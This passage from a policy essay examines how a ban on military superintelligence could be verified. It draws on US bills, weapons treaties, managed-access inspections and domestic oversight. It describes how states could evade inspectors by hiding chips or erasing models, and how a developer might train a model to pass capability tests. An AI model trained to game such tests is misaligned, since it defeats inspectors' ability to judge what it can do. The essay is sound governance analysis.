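The dispute prompted Democrats to propose legal limits on military AI. QOSHE's *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the first bill less than two weeks after the formal break. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon or to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It would also ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

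The defence secretary could waive only the last of these rules, for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job, and tell Congress within five days. He could put some of the details in a classified annex. The waiver is reasonably strict, but he could renew it without limit, and nobody outside his department would have to confirm the error rate.

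In June 2026 U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. An official ranked at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each high-risk application in writing after realistic tests. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using a new category of such applications, but in extraordinary circumstances it could wait until 48 hours afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, also from June, would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons, require detailed records of how targets were chosen and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.

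The Senate referred the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills to its Armed Services Committee, and neither appears to have gone further. Some of their ideas have a better chance in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported in June that the Senate committee's draft of that bill contained similar limits on nuclear launch, lethal force and domestic monitoring. The House and Senate usually settle the final text in December, and they often change or drop provisions like these before then.

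None of these measures would stop the Pentagon from developing ASI. Slotkin's bill restricts only particular uses, and it opens by stating that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces. Gillibrand's approval rule applies only to operational use, which the U.S. Senate text defines to exclude testing and experiments in controlled conditions. Her list of security incidents comes closest to addressing ASI, because it includes the discovery that a model is capable of "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems" if the Pentagon had not been told of that capability.

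The two leading military powers have an even looser arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in China in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The public therefore has only one participant's account, which does not show whether a human has to make the decision or only watch, or what either side would do if the other broke the rule.

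The understanding may still have some value. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments define which decisions are reserved for people. A similar understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but the White House did publish it. Neither understanding limits what the two armies may build.

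### A treaty without inspections and a treaty with them

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty covers armed forces but nobody checks them. The Soviet Union helped to write it, joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

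Even a serious accident did not expose the programme to outsiders. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a weapons plant, but some independent scientists found the official explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and two years later an American-led team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

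That year Russia also agreed to let American and British experts visit its biological sites. The experts saw several civilian sites, but the Russian military never opened its three main laboratories, and the visits stopped. Satellite pictures published in 2024 showed new buildings at one of the three, but nobody outside Russia can be sure what they are for.

Soviet scientists could justify their work on biological weapons by assuming that the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, said he had believed this. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme in 1969, but could not prove it without inspections. Two governments with secret AI laboratories could easily make the same mistake about each other.

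The Chemical Weapons Convention also binds armed forces and gives inspectors access to military sites. It has made armies give up more weapons than almost any other treaty. Member states have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under supervision, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has done less well against small secret stocks. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Six months later, a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Any member could have demanded a challenge inspection in either country, but none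 did.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is useful even if some members keep a few kilograms of nerve agent, because that amount can kill people but cannot win a war. Small violations would matter more under a ban on ASI. If 1,000 hidden chips were enough to build ASI, a treaty that removed 99 per cent of military AI capacity could still fail.

### How managed access works

Managed access is inspection of a secret site under rules that protect unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country cannot simply refuse a challenge inspection. It must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they can watch the exits in the meantime. Before they enter, the hosts may remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. If the hosts will not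 open every building, the inspectors can choose some at random to inspect. If the hosts keep something hidden, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not a weapon.

Militaries have accepted similar rules for nuclear missiles. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases up to 18 times a year. The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. The inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

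Inspectors enforcing an AI ban could also choose at random where to search. Suppose an army declares that 1,000 covered racks in a data centre contain storage equipment and no AI chips. If 100 of them secretly hold AI chips, inspectors who open 30 racks at random have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten racks hold AI chips, the chance is 26 per cent, and inspectors would have to open about 260 racks to raise it to 95 per cent. Ten racks with 32 H100s each would take about three months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

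Chips are hard to remove during an inspection. Ten thousand H100s in ordinary servers weigh about 160 tonnes, so inspectors at the gate would see the lorries. Software is much harder to secure. A computer can copy a two-terabyte model in about half an hour and delete it even faster. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It shortens the delay to 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles that leave during that time, but searches at the gate would not stop an engineer from erasing a model inside.

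Inspectors would therefore need a record that began before they arrived. Governments could register their classified data centres and install sealed power meters and network recorders, then let inspectors read only a total or a yes-or-no answer. For nuclear disarmament, Britain and Norway built a prototype detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer. It measures the radiation from a covered object and shows a green or red light, depending on whether the object appears to contain weapons plutonium.

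Both sides have to trust the instrument, but the hosts fear it will leak secrets and the inspectors fear the hosts have rigged it. One solution is for the two sides to build several identical copies together, then have the inspectors pick one to use and another to take apart. Engineers would still have to adapt all this to AI chips.

The staff would also need security clearance that both governments accept. The treaty draft requires the inspected country to approve the team, which protects its secrets but would also let it reject the people most likely to find something. The draft partly addresses this by having the treaty's agency keep lists of inspectors approved in advance.

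Managed access is harder to use when a ban defines advanced AI by what a model can do, because inspectors would have to test the secret model. The ControlAI draft lets inspectors operate any AI system and order the owner not to watch or record the test, which would stop a company from training its model to pass. A defence ministry would probably insist on watching, because the inspectors would learn what its secret system can do.

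### Checks inside a government

A country's own institutions might find a forbidden project before foreign inspectors arrive. Legislators are best placed to do this because they control the money. American law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a special access programme, its most tightly restricted kind of secret work. But the defence secretary can limit the details of an especially sensitive programme to the committees' senior members, perhaps eight people. These members cannot discuss it with their colleagues, and they seldom have staff who understand AI training.

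Restricted briefings have failed before. From 2002 the CIA told only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about its harsh interrogation of prisoners. The other members learned of it in September 2006, the day President George W. Bush made the programme public. A ban could avoid this by requiring the Pentagon to report every training run above a threshold to all members of the committees, with no waivers.

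Committees can also miss very large projects. In 1994 senators complained that the agency in charge of American spy satellites had not properly told them about its new headquarters near Washington, which cost more than $300 million. The agency had disguised it as a private company's office complex. Power supply and cooling would make a data centre of the same value easier to spot, but only for someone who knew to look.

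Under the British draft, the government would show Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee its full plans for responding to ASI. Those plans would cover threats at home and abroad, but they might not reveal a project run by the government itself. The committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, so a project inside the armed forces might also fall outside its remit.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American departments, have cleared staff and can read secret files. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, as long as he tells Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. The office has kept some independence. In December 2025 it reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of an air strike to a group chat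 from his personal phone. The messages came to light because an official had accidentally added a journalist to the chat, so the case is weak evidence that the office would find a well-hidden project by itself.

Whistleblowers take the greatest personal risk, but the ControlAI draft gives them immunity only from prosecution "under this Part", so it would not protect someone who broke the Official Secrets Act by reporting a classified project. The draft also extends the protections of a 1998 employment law, but that law excludes the armed forces and intelligence agencies and does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. Ministers could fill the gap by naming a security-cleared official to whom anyone could lawfully report a breach.

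The treaty draft goes much further and includes public officials among the whistleblowers it protects. Member governments could not prosecute them, even if they were soldiers who told an international body about a secret base. Any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting would be void, and they and their families would have a right to asylum or similar protection.

The case of Mordechai Vanunu suggests how a state might behave if an insider exposed its secret AI programme. Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. His evidence convinced many experts that Israel had a larger nuclear arsenal than they had thought, but it did not make Israel give up the weapons.

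### Signs that the work has gone secret

The first sign of a banned military programme would probably be its hiring. If the ban closed the leading laboratories and many of their best engineers took jobs at defence contractors that would not describe the work, legislators should ask what those engineers were doing. They should also compare the defence ministry's purchases of chips and electricity with its declared projects. The country's own AI inspectors should be able to enter any building where the purchases did not match the projects.

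Companies may also relabel their work to escape a civilian ban. A developer could offer the army a minor use for its model and ask officials to classify the whole project. Legislators could watch for this by publishing the number of classified AI contracts and waivers each year, even if the contents stayed secret. A few waivers in a crisis would be understandable, but if the number rose every year and ministers never refused a request, exemptions would have become routine.

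Foreign governments would see less, but they could notice which sites a country kept closed to inspectors. A country that admitted inspectors to nearly all of its data centres but repeatedly refused them entry to the same two or three would be following the Russian example. Other members would have to decide whether those sites held ordinary military secrets or a banned AI programme, and their own armed forces would urge them to assume a banned programme.
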